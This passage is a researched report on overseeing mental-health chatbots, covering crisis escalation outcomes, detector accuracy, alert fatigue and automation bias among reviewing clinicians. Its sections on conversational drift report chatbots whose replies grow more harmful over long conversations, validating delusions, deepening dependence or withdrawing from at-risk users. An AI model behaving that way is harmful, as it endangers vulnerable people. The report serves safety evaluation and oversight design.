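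Eight people triggered alerts on weekends, when no staff were on duty. Glasner and colleagues do not report how long these people waited. The longest recorded wait was 58 minutes, so either someone answered the weekend alerts while off duty or those alerts are among the 193 with no recorded time.

Clinicians assessed people with the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions. Four questions cover recent suicidal thoughts and any past suicide attempt. Anyone who answers yes to any of them gets a fifth question, about thoughts of killing themselves right now. The clinicians completed 71 assessments, including repeat assessments of some people. Thirty were negative, 40 were positive without current suicidal thoughts, and one was acute, meaning the person had current suicidal thoughts.

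The share of alerts that were correct therefore depends on the definition: 41 of 71 (58%) if any positive assessment counts, but one of 71 if the result must be acute. Both figures are imperfect. A person counts as positive even if their only yes was about an attempt many years ago, and two of the seven people who screened positive in the first phase had a past attempt but no current suicidal thoughts. Some of the 30 negative results may also have come from people who had told an app something they would not repeat to a stranger on the phone.

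Of the 73 people reached, 44 were already receiving mental health care. Glasner and colleagues suggest that a service could sometimes involve the person's existing clinician instead of the emergency services. This seems sensible, since that clinician knows how the person usually talks about suicide. The app would need to ask for the clinician's name and the user's permission at sign-up, so that nobody has to seek them during a crisis.

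The study's listed affiliations are the psychiatry department at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Digital Therapeutics, a company that appears to be Sona's developer and so has an obvious interest in the results. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the phone calls made anyone safer. To their credit, Glasner and colleagues report the weak numbers as well as the strong ones.

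#### The people nobody reached

The 11.5 minutes measures how fast the clinicians worked, but they failed to reach 99 of the 172 people who triggered alerts.

Only one case in the study was acute. The person's first questionnaire triggered an alert, but clinicians could not reach them by phone, email or text. A month later, the follow-up questionnaire triggered another alert. The person ignored a phone call but answered a text message, and described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. They declined to write a safety plan, and their emergency contact didn't answer. The clinician called the county crisis service, which worked with the police to make a visit. The person said they did not intend to die, received information about local services and stayed at home.

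Nobody knows how ill this person was during the month between the two alerts. The service eventually identified them through a second questionnaire and a text message. A service that used the questionnaire only at sign-up, or followed up only by phone, would probably have missed them.

Others among the 99 may have been in similar danger. If they resembled the people who completed assessments, one or two would have been acute, but that estimate is based on a single case, and the plausible range is from none to about seven. The two groups may also have been very different. Some people don't answer unknown numbers, and others may have avoided the call for fear of what would follow.

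Of the 99 unreached people, 55 talked to Sona again after their first alert, having 546 more conversations in total. In the first phase, 48 of 56 unreached people also talked to it again. The service could therefore still contact them through the chatbot, though continued use doesn't show that someone is safe. The chatbot could have opened the next conversation by mentioning the missed call and asking when a clinician might try again. Glasner and colleagues propose studying such prompts.

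Clinicians reached 42% of people with alerts in the second phase, compared with 31% in the first. Text messages probably helped, since 28 of the 98 successful contacts came that way, but the two phases involved different people. Email did little. Preparing users better for contact from a clinician might also help. In interviews with seven people who had triggered an alert, several appreciated hearing from a clinician, and several were surprised by it, including some who remembered the app's warning that this could happen. One wanted the warning on its own page at sign-up. Another disliked giving an emergency contact's number to someone who had called unexpectedly.

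However, a clearer warning may lead people to hide suicidal thoughts because they know an honest answer will bring a phone call. Glasner and colleagues suggest reserving direct contact for more serious disclosures, which could make people more willing to answer honestly. In one version, the app would ask the follow-up screening questions, and a clinician would call immediately only if the answers indicated acute risk. This would greatly reduce the number of calls, but nobody has yet tested whether people answer those questions truthfully when a chatbot asks them.

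The opening example of a chain of oversight assumed that a team reaches 80% of the patients it tries to contact. At Sona's rate of 42%, help would arrive in about a third of risky cases instead of 63%. For Sona, reaching more of the patients it tries to contact would probably do more good than further improving the detector.

### The same steps with different patients

Other services report very different numbers, mostly because they admit different people. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a low-risk pilot by the American company Spring Health, which had set its detector to over-flag. Clinicians reviewed all ten flagged transcripts within two hours, and no alert led to a phone call.

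Five of the ten alerts concerned possible self-harm, but the users had been talking about things like fear of dying during a panic attack or the death of someone they loved. Two alerts concerned harm to others, and three concerned harm from others, including ordinary conflicts. These look like false alarms. But the pilot had excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, so a low rate of real danger was to be expected. The clinicians also judged the risk from the transcript alone. At Sona, a call followed every alert, so a clinician could hear things the user had not typed.

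MindSpot offers a much larger comparison. In the year to June 2014, 9,061 people completed its assessment and agreed to the use of their data.

| | Sona, second phase | Spring Health pilot | MindSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 650 | 125 | 9,061 |
| Triggered an alert, or reported suicidal thoughts at MindSpot | 172 (26.5%) | 10 (8%) | 2,366 (26.1%) |
| Urgent referral or welfare check | 1 (0.2%) | 0 | 51 (0.6%) |

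At MindSpot, 213 patients (2.4%) reported a suicidal plan or intention, a group that falls between the second and third rows of the table. Staff phoned all of them, and most were able to complete a safety plan. The 51 who could not satisfactorily assure staff of their safety went to urgent care. Nearly all accepted a referral to a local service. Staff called an ambulance for one patient, who had taken an overdose, and contacted the police in three cases.

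MindSpot's patients had more severe depression symptoms than Sona's users, with an average PHQ-9 score of 15.6 compared with 10.1, so more urgent referrals are to be expected. They had also sought treatment, whereas Sona's users had joined a paid study, which may largely explain why MindSpot's therapists reached so many more people. A commercial chatbot probably has both kinds of user, and it would be risky to plan for either rate without counting how many there are of each.

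Of the 51 urgent referrals, 48 came at assessment, before treatment began. If a chatbot skips this assessment, the same crises will come up during its conversations.

#### What happened years later

Few services know what later happened to the people they escalated and the people they didn't. *Circumstances of suicide after registration with a national digital mental health service* (Nielssen, Staples and colleagues, 2023) linked the records of 59,033 people who registered with MindSpot from 2013 to 2016 to Australia's register of deaths. MindSpot had urgently referred 285 of them. Ninety of the 59,033 had died by suicide by the end of 2018.

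Sixty-four of the deaths came within two years of the person's last contact with the clinic, and only four of those people had been urgently referred. About 1.4% of the urgently referred group died in that period, compared with 0.1% of everyone else on the register. But the rest of the register was 200 times larger, so it accounted for nearly all the deaths.

About a third of those who died had not reported suicidal thoughts to MindSpot. For all 90, the average gap between last contact and death was 560 days, and many had separated from a partner or been bereaved in the meantime. Of those with available records, 87% were receiving face-to-face care around the time of death. Nielssen and colleagues think the small number of deaths among referred patients suggests that the referrals worked. They may be right, but the data can't show this without a comparison group of similar patients who were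 not referred.

Escalation is a way to respond to a current crisis, but it predicts future ones poorly. A company shouldn't assume that everyone who triggers no alert will be safe for the coming year, and it would be unfair to count every later death as a failure of its detector.

### How often an alert is right

Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's conversation detector on a public set of dialogues that clinicians had labelled. The detector, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, flagged all 58 dialogues with ongoing, active suicidal thoughts (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 safe ones (99.4% specificity).

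Even a detector this accurate produces mostly false alerts when risky conversations are rare enough. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were risky, the detector would flag all 100, along with about 647 of the 99,900 safe ones (2 in every 309). Its positive predictive value would be 100 ÷ 747, or about 13%.

| Per 100,000 conversations | 1 in 1,000 is risky | 1 in 100 is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations flagged | 100 | 1,000 |
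| Safe conversations flagged | 647 | 641 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 61% |
| If specificity is really 97.7% | 4% | 31% |
| If specificity is really 99.8% | 33% | 83% |

The specificity estimate rests on only two false alarms in the test, so the last two rows show its plausible range. One more or one fewer would have changed the forecast considerably.

The first column is probably closer for general chatbots, given OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of users a week, while the second may be closer for a mental health app. Stamatis and colleagues found signs of suicide or self-harm risk in at most 2.7% of 20,000 conversations with Ash, though this includes people describing the past. The same detector's alerts could therefore be mostly right in a therapy app but mostly wrong in a general assistant. How clinicians respond after a run of false alerts is a separate, large problem.

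The real positive predictive value of conversation alerts at Sona is unknown. Clinicians completed 21 assessments after these alerts, but Glasner and colleagues report the results together with those of 50 assessments that followed questionnaire alerts.

### What detectors miss

The 100% sensitivity comes from an easy test. For the benchmark in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn real Reddit posts into 600 dialogues of about 15 turns each. Clinicians then marked the turn where a possible crisis first appeared and the turn where its nature became explicit. Sona's test used only the 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and 309 with no ongoing crisis and no early warning. It left out the other 233, which contained the harder cases, such as passive wishes to be dead, self-harm without suicidal intent, and hints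 that never became explicit.

Byun and colleagues found that models are much better at recognising that a dialogue contains a crisis than at identifying when it begins. They measured this with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a score from 0 to 100. The best general model they tested scored 70 for naming the right crises in a dialogue and 57 when it also had to find the right turn. In one example, a person said they were "officially 100 days clean", and none of the six models shown recognised this as a sign of past self-harm. In another, a person described a partner bandaging their cuts, and most of the models concluded that the cuts were self-harm before the person had explained them.

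Real users can be even harder to interpret. One person using Ash had set up a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. Later messages that contained only the code did not trigger the detector. The chatbot, which had access to the earlier explanation, recognised the code and gave crisis resources. Clinicians found 80 risky conversations that Ash's detector had missed, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. Their result supports having two independent safeguards, although the second one here, the chatbot, directed people to help without involving a clinician.

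*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 49 models and eight clinicians classified 400 statements, some of them suicidal, inserted at different points in therapy transcripts and invented conversations. The models did worse as the preceding conversation got longer. Length apparently did not affect the clinicians, whose average F1 was 86 both with no preceding conversation and after 200 turns.

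Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' score at 200 turns, so the decline doesn't mean that clinicians should replace the detectors. When Kalinich and colleagues repeated the instructions after a long therapy conversation, the models regained most of their lost performance. Repeating them helped much less when the earlier text was adversarial.

### Risk that builds up over many messages

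A detector checks what the patient has said for signs of danger, but the chatbot's own replies can also become more harmful as a conversation goes on. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 810 simulated conversations with nine general chatbots. A language model played users with signs of depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or a strong fear of abandonment. Each simulated user also had a goal, such as getting a belief confirmed, getting a risky plan approved or becoming close to the chatbot. An LLM judge rated the replies for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

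On average, the ratings rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for the simulated users with mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong after the first exchange, and some recovered. Part of the rise may come from the study's design, because the simulated user tried to provoke a bad reply and usually stopped once it got one, so the worst reply would tend to come last. For the same reason, the results don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

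A further experiment gives better evidence that one bad reply leads to others. The researchers rewrote the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation to make it safer, then let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were also safer for at least the next five exchanges. The improvement was only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so one correction helps but isn't enough to fix the conversation. Clinicians who read transcripts the next day are too late to make even this small improvement to the conversations they review.

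The chatbots differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to the minimum of 1, and newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Bad results therefore aren't inevitable, but a company that builds a therapy tool on a cheaper or older model can't assume the tool will be as safe as one built on the best model. The study had public British funding, and Microsoft, which employs one of the researchers, paid for the comparison with clinicians' ratings.

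Standard tests tend to be too short to detect this kind of drift. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of simulated crisis conversations, includes 419 with more than one user message, and 416 of those have exactly three.

#### A layer that changes the reply

Sword Health, a digital health company, has tested a safety layer meant to act during the conversation (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*). A small classifier checks each new message together with everything before it. If it suspects a risk, a second model assesses whether the danger is real or whether the person is exaggerating or describing the past. If the second model confirms the risk, the software gives the chatbot a clinical protocol to follow in its next reply.

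To test the protocol, the researchers ran simulated conversations until the layer first confirmed a risk, then continued each one twice, once with the protocol and once without. Five psychologists rated the replies without being told that there were two versions. With the protocol, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B, and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. The open model gained more mostly because it did so badly without the protocol.

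The study calls a proper response "escalation", but this doesn't involve passing the case to a person. The chatbot asks about safety, gives suitable crisis resources and follows up. This is still a real improvement. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* notes that a chatbot can fail by never asking directly about safety or by offering general coping advice when someone needs immediate help, and that such a reply may still sound compassionate.

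The layer detected 92% of risky conversations but only 57% of the individual risky turns. In 55% of the risky conversations, it first raised the alarm at the same turn as the psychologists. In 35% it was at least one turn late, and in about 8% it never raised an alarm, which is a clear failure. When more than one psychologist considered a conversation unsafe, they chose the same turn only 61% of the time. *DistressBench* also reports that clinicians' turn-by-turn safety labels were unreliable. An alarm that comes one turn late may therefore reflect a difference of opinion.

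The layer also flagged 15% of safe conversations. If it paged a clinician for every flag and one conversation in 100 were risky, about 6% of the pages would be correct. A false alarm matters far less here because the layer only changes the chatbot's next reply. But Areias and colleagues, most of whom work for Sword Health, did not measure how users who were not at risk reacted to sudden questions about suicide.

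Safety measures can also make a chatbot withdraw from the people who most need to keep talking. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) found that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk. This is the opposite of good clinical practice, and users may feel abandoned. The psychologists in the Sword Health study saw no clear loss of warmth with the layer switched on, though they often disagreed about this.

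### Harm without a crisis phrase

Some people come to harm without saying anything that a suicide detector should flag. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article, describes users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. They may use the chatbot compulsively, think about little else, lose sleep and withdraw from other people, although no single reply looks unsafe.

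One possible explanation, from Weilnhammer and colleagues, is that much of what makes a chatbot pleasant helps most people and harms a few. Agreement can reassure someone who doubts themselves, but it can also strengthen the belief of someone who is becoming convinced that strangers are sending them messages. Constant availability may comfort a lonely person but deepen the dependence of someone who is terrified of being left. A filter that checks replies one at a time would correctly pass "that sounds really hard, I'm always here for you", because nothing is wrong with that reply on its own.

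Software also seems to be better at detecting warning signs in what patients say than mistakes by the chatbot. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a monitor that reviews whole transcripts, using 100 conversations written by clinicians. It caught every case in which the user indicated thoughts of self-harm, but only 74% of the cases in which the AI therapist responded badly to such thoughts and 68% of those in which the AI therapist was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate. A service that uses software only to detect crisis phrases is therefore using it for the task it does best, but people still have to find most of the chatbot's mistakes.

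The usual questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, don't fill the gap because they have no questions about delusions or dependence on a chatbot. Someone becoming manic may also feel wonderful and score well on both. A treating clinician who sees the patient every week has a better chance of noticing these problems, especially by asking how much time the patient spends with the chatbot and who else they have talked to.

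Usage records could provide another trigger, since a company already knows when and for how long each person uses the app. A large change in one person's habits, such as going from 20 minutes after dinner to five hours after midnight, would be a better trigger than night use alone. Most of Sonar's students write late in the evening or early in the morning, and few of them are losing touch with reality. After a large change, a clinician could call to ask how the person has been sleeping, but the change wouldn't justify a welfare check.

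## Why reviewing clinicians miss things: alert fatigue and automation bias

A clinician who receives an alert or opens a transcript can still miss the danger in it. Alert fatigue leads reviewers to dismiss warnings that deserve attention. Automation bias leads them to accept the software's assessment, including when it raises no alert. Reducing alert fatigue can make automation bias more dangerous. If a service sends fewer alerts, clinicians will probably take each one more seriously, but more conversations will have no alert, and a reviewer who trusts the software won't open those.

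Nobody seems to have measured alert fatigue or automation bias in clinicians who review therapy chatbots. Glasner and colleagues counted alerts and successful calls at Sona, but those counts can't show whether the clinicians' attention slipped over the month. Scult and colleagues believe that Grow Therapy's selective review reduces both problems, but they base this on general research on attention, not on tests of their own reviewers. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns about automation bias in psychology but takes its evidence from general medicine. Nearly all the evidence below comes from prescribing, medical imaging and patient messages, so applying it to therapy transcripts is an inference.

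### Too many alerts, or too many false ones

"Alert fatigue" covers two problems, overload and learned disregard. Overloaded clinicians would respond to each alert if they had time to think about it. Clinicians with learned disregard have the time, but dismiss alerts out of habit because they have found that the alerts are usually false. Hiring a second clinician helps with overload but not with learned disregard.

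Most of the research concerns medication alerts, which warn doctors that a drug they are ordering may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. Doctors can follow or override these alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a December 2025 review, gives override rates of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87% for drug interactions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, also mentions override rates above 90%. The 49% to 96% range dates back to at least 2006, since a 2017 paper attributes it to a review from that year.

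Clinicians sometimes have good reasons to override an alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, most often because they planned to measure the pressure again, check the patient's chart or talk to the patient first.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to clear these drugs. Doctors accepted 63% of the alerts. They accepted 96% when the records didn't show that the patient had used such a drug before, but only 40% when the patient had, presumably because many of those patients had tolerated it. The acceptance rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so doctors don't inevitably tire of a well-targeted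 alert.

A therapy service should therefore interpret its own override rate carefully, because a clinician who closes an alert after seeing that the user was describing a film has done the job properly. To find out whether clinicians are dismissing alerts correctly or because they are tired, someone has to reread a sample of the conversations that triggered the dismissed alerts.

#### A crowded screen matters more than a busy year

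In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the causes of alert fatigue. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about things like vaccines and screening tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

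Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder. But the chance of accepting a given reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, so two extra reminders would roughly halve it. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

The researchers found little sign that clinicians got used to an alert over time. Only one of six new reminders began with a high acceptance rate that then fell. It was for flu vaccines, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study, in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

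The New York study compared clinicians with one another but did not check which alerts needed a response. It is also unclear whether repeated reminders did harm by adding clutter or by teaching clinicians that reminders rarely contain anything new. Ancker and colleagues mention "probability matching", in which people come to respond to about the share of alarms that turn out to be real. A reviewer who did this with a detector whose alerts are right 7% of the time would respond to about 7% of them. If the reviewer couldn't tell real alerts from false ones, about 93% of the real ones would go unanswered.

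Repeat alerts are common in chatbot monitoring too. At Sona, 112 of the 284 alerts (39%) concerned someone who had already triggered one that month. In the New York clinics, clinicians dismissed 88% of repeat reminders when they had dismissed the first one, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Cutting repeats, as Ancker and colleagues suggest, makes sense for vaccine reminders but would be dangerous in chatbot monitoring, because Sona's clinicians reached the study's one acutely suicidal person only after a second alert. It would be better to keep the repeats and show the clinician what has changed since the last alert and whether anyone reached the person.

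Hospital staff describe similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covered 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 and mainly positive effects in 14. In some studies, staff ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason.

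### Interrupting the clinician or waiting to be noticed

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a suicide-risk prompt should interrupt clinicians in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. At check-in, a statistical model used each patient's records to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the software randomly chose between a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician and the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a side panel. The software showed one of these prompts at 596 of 7,732 visits (8%).

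| | Pop-up | Side panel only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician's notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

A year earlier, without any prompt, clinicians had recorded an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk, so the side panel seems to have had no effect. The pop-up worked much better, but clinicians who agreed to an assessment recorded one only about half the time. Some may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, and others may have clicked whichever option closed the window fastest.

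The trial can't show whether the extra assessments helped anyone, because neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions during the following 30 days.

The study also can't show how long clinicians would keep responding to pop-ups. Seventy-one clinicians received 289 in total over six months, about four each. A clinician answering alerts full-time for a chatbot could easily see more than four in a morning. The result supports interrupting clinicians for rare and serious alerts, but interruptions may soon lose their advantage if a service uses them for every alert.

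Grow Therapy notifies therapists of serious safety events through its online portal, which is closer to the side panel than to the pop-up. The comparison is loose, because a notice that a client has just described suicidal thoughts is far more alarming than an estimated risk of 3%. Still, Grow could easily check how many of these notices therapists open within an hour.

### Accepting a wrong answer

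Researchers measure automation bias by giving doctors advice that contains deliberate mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half received the model's real advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

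The first group chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time and the second 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second was right on only about 62% of the altered ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the advice. The effect on those who read the errors may therefore have been larger.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell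 from 80% to 20%.

Doctors can even abandon a correct answer they have already written down. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. After seeing the model's advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

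In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought one of the model's sources supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more plausible. Even so, the difference is large enough to worry a chatbot company that shows reviewers a risk rating with a convincing quotation from the transcript, because the quotation can be accurate even when the rating is wrong.

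#### Evidence that reviewers do better

In these experiments, the software was wrong far more often than a good product would be. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, the researchers judged that a right answer had become a wrong one because the pathologist adopted the AI's error. That is about one AI error in ten, a much smaller share than in the experiments with planted errors, though the pathologists may have got some of the other cases wrong even without help.

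*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's report from notes by doctors who didn't, and it did barely better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few wrong diagnoses.

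Doctors also ignore good advice from AI. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 101 American generalist physicians on real requests for specialist advice. Access to AI improved their answers, but they often left out AI suggestions that would have raised their scores. Training reviewers to be generally more suspicious could therefore make some of their decisions worse. They need to learn when to be suspicious, which is hard in therapy because a reviewer who wrongly accepts a "good" score for a conversation may never find out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

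### Approving messages that software has drafted

Clinicians who approve AI-drafted messages to patients do much the same job as Sonar's coaches. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes writing from scratch and sometimes starting from a draft by GPT-4o. When they could edit the draft directly, they changed only 34 of 144 drafts (24%). One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

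The surgeons did catch serious mistakes. One draft assured patients that nobody would put a needle in their eye, and a surgeon corrected it. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated answers written from scratch as harmful 14 times and edited drafts 7 times. The drafts also cut the average time per answer from 52 to 28 seconds. So drafts can improve answers despite automation bias, if the drafts are good enough. But the drafts contained no planted errors, so we don't know what share of errors the surgeons would have caught.

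Clinicians at work are often much choosier. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19% of the drafts they were offered. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to look through.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to count the errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded. Clinicians seem to have filtered out many bad drafts, especially those with obvious faults such as the wrong name or an incomplete answer. Subtler faults, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used, but the difference was 1.1 percentage points,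 or one or two messages out of 132, and could easily be chance. The counts also come from unedited drafts, and clinicians may have fixed some errors before sending.

These clinicians could ignore a draft and write their own reply. Sonar's coaches handle many conversations at once, so they have less time to write their own. They are probably more prone to automation bias, but nobody has tested this.

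### Not looking because no alert came

Automation bias can also mean failing to act because the software gave no prompt. This is probably the more important form in therapy services, where most conversations never trigger an alert.

A similar problem occurred in breast screening, where older software marked suspicious areas on mammograms but sometimes failed to mark a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, found that readers using the software were less likely to spot these unmarked cancers than readers without it. Readers using the software were still supposed to examine the whole image, but they seem to have been reassured by the missing mark.

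A therapist whose client uses a monitored chatbot could react in the same way. The therapist might have asked about suicidal thoughts at every session before, but may come to think the question is unnecessary once software checks every message. If so, a detector that catches nine out of ten risky conversations could still make the client less safe, because the therapist has stopped looking for the risks it misses. A company could test this by comparing how often therapists record a risk assessment before and after their clients start using the tool.

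Omissions are hard to notice even in a document that a clinician reads, like the g-AMIE draft note that left out a possible need for hospital care. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions may be especially difficult to find. A reviewer of therapy transcripts has the same difficulty when a chatbot responds warmly to someone in despair but never asks whether they are thinking of suicide.

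### Does a better chatbot make its reviewer worse?

Scult and colleagues argue against reviewing every conversation, partly because reviewers must watch for increasingly rare errors as AI becomes more accurate. They write that even highly motivated people struggle to do this for more than 30 minutes.

This idea goes back to the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed signals during long watches in the Second World War. *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which people sat alone for two hours, watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and a little over a quarter in each of the later ones.

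Performance dropped after 30 minutes but then held roughly steady, and people still caught nearly three quarters of the jumps at the end of two hours. Mackworth also found ways to prevent most of the drop, such as alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests or immediately telling people whether they had responded correctly.

Later research studied the effect of a target's rarity separately from the effect of how long people had been watching. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a simplified version of checking luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and lean towards answering "nothing there".

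This supports the first half of the argument, because reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But patients are affected by the number of errors missed, which can fall even when the share missed rises. The table applies the volunteers' miss rates to 10,000 chatbot replies, assuming that people miss errors in replies as often as they miss targets in pictures.

| Bad replies per 10,000 | Share missed | Caught by the reviewer | Reaching patients uncorrected |
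|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7% | 4,650 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 840 | 160 |
| 100 | 30% | 70 | 30 |

Patients can be safer with a more accurate chatbot even if the reviewing clinician misses a larger share of its errors, because there are fewer errors to miss. More errors would reach patients only if the miss rate rose by a larger factor than the error rate fell. If errors become ten times rarer, that is impossible when the clinician was already missing more than a tenth of them, because the miss rate cannot exceed 100%.

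The main problem is that review achieves less. In the last row, the reviewer reads 10,000 replies to catch 70 bad ones, and most employers would eventually ask whether that was a good use of time. A company might also take a reviewer's few reported mistakes as proof that the chatbot is ready for more severely ill patients, when the reviewer has only become less likely to notice mistakes. If it then admits those patients, the rare errors that remain will do more harm.

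#### Reasons to doubt the laboratory results

Staying alert should be easier when reading a transcript than when watching a clock, because a transcript has a story and the reader sets the pace. But reading hundreds of mild conversations about exam stress could become almost as dull.

Some of the errors in rare-target experiments may also come from hasty key presses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. In later experiments with harder searches, the extra misses remained even when people could correct themselves. A reviewing clinician can usually reopen a conversation, but will do so only if something prompts them to reconsider.

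In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same images in a laboratory session where half of all cases had cancer. The laboratory differed in other ways too, but the rarity of cancer in normal screening probably explains much of the gap.

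*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016) examined whether tiredness affected the screening of about 1.2 million women in England. Two people read each woman's mammograms. In half of the batches, the second reader read them in reverse order, so that the two readers wouldn't both be tired for the same women. This made no difference to the number of cancers found, and detection didn't fall as readers worked through a batch. Trained professionals who read at their own pace in manageable batches therefore seem able to stay attentive, even though fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

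These studies suggest that the rarity of bad conversations is a bigger worry than reviewers' tiredness. They don't show that full review is useless, or that it makes a service less safe, as Scult and colleagues suggest it might. A reviewer who misses 30% of bad conversations still catches 70% of them, and without review those patients would get no help from a reviewer.

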